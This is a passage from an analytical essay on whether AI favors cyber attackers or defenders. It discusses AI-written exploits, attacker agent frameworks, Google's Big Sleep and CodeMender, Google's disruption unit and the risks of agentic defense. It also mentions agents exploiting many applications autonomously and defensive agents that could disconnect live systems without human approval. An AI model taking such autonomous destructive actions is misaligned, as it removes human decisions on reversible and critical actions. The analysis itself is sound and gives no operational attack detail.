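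AI also produces many exploits that do not work. After the makers of PHP, a programming language that many websites use, patched two flaws on October 21, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most of them did nothing, and AI had probably written them. A count of AI-written exploits would therefore exaggerate the danger. Still, an automated attacker loses little from each failed attempt, can keep trying against thousands of websites, and needs only a few successes.

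GTIG wrote in its 2025 forecast that attackers' resources would partly determine how fast they adopted AI. Agents that run day and night can use a lot of computing, and some criminals have avoided paying for it by taking over companies' cloud accounts and running AI systems there. Matthews reports that some victims faced more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day.

Agents that act without restriction also leave many recognizable traces, which for now makes these frameworks easier to detect. This is the weakness in GTIG's original reasoning, since an agent does not hold back as a careful intruder would. A criminal who breaks into websites in bulk can accept that many victims will notice, but a spy who wants to stay in a ministry's network for years has to avoid detection. This may help explain why GTIG found its most automated case on a careless operator's server and not in a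 long espionage campaign. Google expects the frameworks to become harder to detect and to need people less, so defenders may not be able to rely on these traces for long.

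## Whether AI favors attackers or defenders

Huntley argued in a 2024 talk, before GTIG had seen attackers use agents, that AI would help defenders more than attackers. Nikkei Asia's *Google’s Approach to Security in the Age of AI* quotes him as saying that attackers had held "an overwhelming advantage" so far but that the balance of power "may change". The headline had him predicting more firmly that AI "will flip" the advantage.

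### Huntley's argument

Huntley started from the problem that defenders must protect every system they have, while an attacker needs only one flaw. AI could change this because it can take over routine monitoring and search huge amounts of log data for signs of an attack much faster than people can. He gave three reasons for optimism. First, Google and other technology companies hold vast amounts of security data for AI to use. Second, AI is an "equalizer" that gives weaker organizations defenses that only strong ones used to have. Third, automated defenses built into widely used platforms work around the clock, even for an organization with no security officer.

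The starting point is somewhat overstated, because an attacker who gets in through one flaw usually has to take more steps before stealing anything valuable, and defenders can notice any of those steps.

The data argument depends on how well defenders know their own systems. In July 2026 Francis deSouza, chief operating officer of Google Cloud, wrote that defenders have a "decisive" advantage because they know where their systems are, how their applications behave and who is responsible for them. But many defenders don't know these things. Three months earlier, in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, deSouza (2026) had described organizations that track flaws in local spreadsheets and overlook some systems entirely. An attacker who uses an AI agent to scan everything such a company has on the internet may soon know more about those systems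 than the company does.

TeamPCP's six-hour theft suggests that AI also narrows the gap between weaker and stronger attackers. Among defenders, the effect depends on whether weaker organizations can get and afford the tools. According to a commentary from RUSI, a British defense think tank, even basic defense will come to require access to the new AI tools. Organizations without access would then fall further behind.

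Huntley's point about platforms is the most convincing of the three. He said Gmail blocks 99.9% of phishing and spam before it reaches the inbox. That figure includes ordinary spam, so it is weak evidence of how well Gmail blocks carefully targeted messages. But Google runs Gmail itself, so it can improve the filter for all users at once without them having to install anything.

### Whether patches arrive in time

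Most organizations also run software that they have to update themselves. Finding a flaw in that software with AI helps defenders only if the maker writes a patch and customers install it before attackers exploit the flaw. If AI helps makers fix more flaws, attackers like the operator of exploit_agent also get more patches to study, and customers who are slow to install them may end up worse off. deSouza wrote in April 2026 that the time between a flaw's disclosure and its use by attackers had "already largely vanished".

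Installing every patch immediately has its own risks. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, mentions outages that worried US policymakers and seem to have come partly from widespread patching of flaws AI had found. Updates can also contain malicious code. In March 2026 attackers added such code to Trivy, an open-source tool that checks software for flaws, including to existing versions. SiliconANGLE's *Adversaries log in* (2026) reports that Mandiant knew of more than 1,000 affected cloud software environments. A company that installs every update immediately is better protected against exploit_agent but more exposed to attacks like the one on Trivy.

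### Big Sleep and CodeMender

Google's main evidence that AI can put defenders ahead is Big Sleep, which its AI laboratory Google DeepMind and its security research team Project Zero introduced in November 2024. Somewhat like a human researcher, Big Sleep reads a program's code, looks for places where the program could go wrong, and runs tests to check them.

In July 2025 Joyce described what Google believed was the first time an AI agent had directly foiled an attempt to exploit a flaw. Attackers knew about a flaw in SQLite, database software that many other programs contain, and were about to use it. The agent, Big Sleep, identified the flaw using GTIG's intelligence, and Google reported it for patching before the attackers could act. Joyce wrote that a person would have had to compare two versions of the source code by hand.

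The SQLite case is good evidence that AI can find a flaw before attackers use it, at least when it has help. GTIG's intelligence pointed Big Sleep to SQLite, and few defenders have intelligence of that quality. Joyce did not name the attackers or explain how GTIG knew they were about to attack, so outsiders cannot judge how narrowly the attack was avoided. Makers of programs that contain SQLite also had to pass the fix on to their own users.

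Once a flaw is found, CodeMender writes a repair and checks it before offering it to programmers in the tools they already use. It can also rewrite code to prevent a whole class of memory-handling errors. This could shorten the time it takes to produce a patch, but not the time customers take to install it. deSouza's 2026 articles promote both Big Sleep and CodeMender but don't update Google's 2025 count of the flaws Big Sleep found. They also don't give the number of CodeMender's repairs that developers accepted, which would be a better measure of progress.

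### From defense to disruption

Joyce devoted her keynote at the RSA Conference in March 2026 to disrupting attackers, and used it to launch a Google disruption unit. According to the keynote's abstract, in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Active Defense, the Congressional Agenda, Teen Hackers, and Critical Infrastructure Resilience*, companies should go beyond sharing information and "impose real costs" on attackers. According to Washington Technology's *Google launches threat disruption unit, stops short of calling it ‘offensive’* (2026), Joyce argued that running the infrastructure attackers abuse gives private companies technical capabilities that government agencies sometimes lack. She wanted disruption to become "the status quo in our industry".

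To show the urgency, Joyce cited the fall in hand-off times to 22 seconds, which Lohrmann (2026) dates to between 2022 and 2025 in *RSAC 2026 Highlights*. AI agents probably explain little of this fall, because Joyce wrote in July 2025 that GTIG had seen nothing like an agentic attack.

The unit gets court orders to take down infrastructure, publicly exposes hacking groups and changes Google's products to block further intrusions. Joyce called this "active defense" and said it was not "hacking back", which usually means breaking into an attacker's systems to damage them.

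Google had already taken court-backed action against two botnets, networks of hijacked devices, in 2021 and 2025 (Uren, 2025, *Google Sharpens Its Cyber Knife*). In January 2026 it acted against IPidea, a service that disguised attackers' traffic by sending it through ordinary people's devices. Mitchell reports that more than 500 threat actors had used the service. Google sued companies that sold it and seized infrastructure, and Joyce said partners saw a 90% reduction in devices relaying IPidea's traffic. By July Google had also acted with the FBI against NetNut, a similar network.

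The main legal objection is that US law forbids companies from carrying out many offensive operations. Sean Cairncross, who leads White House cyber policy, also said in March 2026 that he did not want private companies hacking for the government. Joyce replied that the unit makes "legal and ethical use of intelligence to protect our own platforms". Uren finds it reassuring when a company acts only on its own products, compared with proposals to license private hackers to pursue a wide range of criminals. But Charles Carmakal, Mandiant's chief technology officer, said the unit's work was "not just about disabling things within the Google ecosystem", and IPidea's network of household devices extended well beyond Google's platforms. Court orders address the legal objection well where courts have power, but they do little about servers in countries that ignore them.

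A practical objection to disruption is that nobody knows how well it works. CyberScoop's *Google previews cyber ‘disruption unit’* quotes Megan Stifel of the Institute for Security and Technology, who asked about more aggressive action in general, "Is this working? How do we know?" The 90% figure measures the damage to IPidea, not whether attacks fell, and IPidea's users may have moved to another service. Uren sees hopeful signs that takedowns have splintered ransomware gangs but concedes that no reliable metrics confirm that harm has decreased.

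Some people also fear escalation, because the United States depends heavily on technology and so has a lot to lose. Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, replied that other countries are now just as dependent and that America's adversaries already attack its hospitals and utilities. He was defending cyber offense in general, which is riskier than anything Google has proposed.

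Disruption can work against attackers who use AI, because they still need servers and often need accounts with AI companies. But no company can take back an open model once attackers have downloaded it.

### The 98% claim

Joyce also says AI has improved Google's own defensive work. GTIG monitors the dark web, a part of the internet reachable only with special software, where criminals trade and talk. Older tools searched for matching words and raised many false alarms, partly because criminals use slang. Google trained Gemini to interpret that slang. In April 2026 Joyce told Mitchell, "We're looking now at a 98% accuracy rate versus a 90% false positive rate."

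These figures may not measure the same thing. Accuracy usually means the share of all posts that a tool sorts correctly. Here, a "90% false positive rate" probably means that 90% of the old tools' alerts were wrong. When few posts matter, a very accurate tool can still produce mostly false alerts.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a tool reads 1,000,000 posts, of which 1,000 matter, and is right 98% of the time about both kinds:

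| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts that matter | 980 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Posts that do not matter | 19,980 | 979,020 | 999,000 |

The tool raises 20,960 alerts, about 95% of them false. That would be slightly worse than the old method, by the measure Joyce seems to have used for it. A tool that never raised an alert would be 99.9% accurate on the same posts.

Joyce may have meant that 98% of the new alerts are correct, which would be a remarkable improvement. In the example, the tool could then raise only about 20 false alerts among 999,000 irrelevant posts. To settle this, Google would need to test both methods on the same posts and publish the number of posts, how many mattered and who decided that. It would also need to publish what share of each method's alerts were correct and what share of the important posts each method found. Until then, the claim is weak evidence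 of how far AI has reduced analysts' work.

### The call for agentic defense

In November 2026, Hultquist said that defenders could not rely on manual effort to keep up and "will have to embrace agentic defense" or risk falling behind, according to The Hill. In that statement, he did not specify how much agents should do on their own, which is the point of disagreement. Agentic defense can mean an agent that summarizes an alert or one that disconnects a server without asking anyone. A false alert mostly wastes an analyst's time, but an agent that acts on one can shut down a working system.

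Unit 42, the threat intelligence arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, warned that AI had tipped the balance toward attackers (Kapko, 2026, *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power*). The group was investigating an attack in which someone used an agentic framework to exploit 50 applications and other weaknesses at one customer in under ten hours. Sam Rubin, who leads Unit 42, estimated that this would have taken at least ten days before AI.

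That is one case and one estimate, from a company that also sells defenses. Unit 42 based its broader judgment partly on its own tests of advanced models, so the judgment covers what attackers could do as well as what they had done. Still, Unit 42's forecasting record makes the warning somewhat more credible. In April 2026 Anthropic let Palo Alto Networks and other companies use its Mythos model to find and fix flaws. Unit 42 expected at the time that attackers would have similar abilities within a year, and five months later Rubin saw the first signs of them in real attacks.

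The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) agreed that attackers had an advantage but doubted that agentic defense was ready. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports that Dave Chismon, one of the NCSC's chief technology officers, argued that attackers get a clear signal because an exploit either works or fails, and that AI tools handle such signals well. Defenders often cannot tell whether an action has worked, and a bad patch or firewall rule can cause the outage they wanted to prevent. Chismon concluded that a person has to weigh each action and answer for it. He did not oppose agentic defense, and the NCSC is building its own agentic system, Cyber Shield, to find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure. But he wrote that organizations "cannot risk just waiting for agentic defence".

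In November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that none of the weaknesses involved were new, and that good security practice could have prevented "nearly everything" the agency had seen. This is compatible with Unit 42's warning, because preventable attacks can still succeed when many organizations have neglected the basics for years and AI now finds their mistakes in minutes.

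The NCSC's reassurance may also soon be out of date. On December 1, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the agency told all organizations to reassess their risk. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) explains that two AI models had solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, which contained no planted flaw. If attackers can routinely find unknown flaws, patching known ones will stop a smaller share of attacks.

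Much of the disagreement with Huntley is about timing. deSouza expects AI to make software harder to exploit than ever, but only after a dangerous transition. Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, compares the coming years to a forest fire that does widespread damage but also clears the brush. So Huntley could be right about the long run and Unit 42 about 2026. But defenders will have the long-run advantage only if they repair or replace their old systems.

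### Advice that needs no particular product

The best-supported advice is to do ordinary security work faster. This means knowing which systems an organization has, putting fewer of them on the internet, and installing patches within hours on those that remain exposed, automatically where possible. The NCSC recommends much of this, and it fits the November cases, in which attackers mainly looked for flaws that already had patches. In an April article to which Hultquist contributed, deSouza likewise advises organizations with weak security programs to build a reliable foundation before they pursue advanced AI. Hultquist's call for agentic defense is therefore best read as an addition to this basic work.

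Software makers also have good reason to search their own code with AI, since attackers will search it if they don't. Big Sleep and the work with Mythos both support this advice, and any sufficiently capable model would work.

Chismon's approach to agents that act on live systems is more convincing than a general call to embrace them. He suggests starting with low-risk uses, such as summarizing threat intelligence for analysts. Defenders would then use the NCSC's framework to assess each further use by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. By that standard, an agent might be allowed to isolate one employee's laptop for an hour, but a person would still decide whether to change a hospital's firewall.

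The evidence is weakest for buying a complete AI defense platform. deSouza wrote that the bank Morgan Stanley, working with Google Cloud and its subsidiary Wiz, cut its average time to detect threats by 99.9%, from 45 minutes to 90 seconds or less. A fall from 45 minutes to 90 seconds is a cut of only about 97%, so the figures may describe different things, such as detecting a threat and stopping it. Google has not compared the bank with a similar one that improved its security without the platform.
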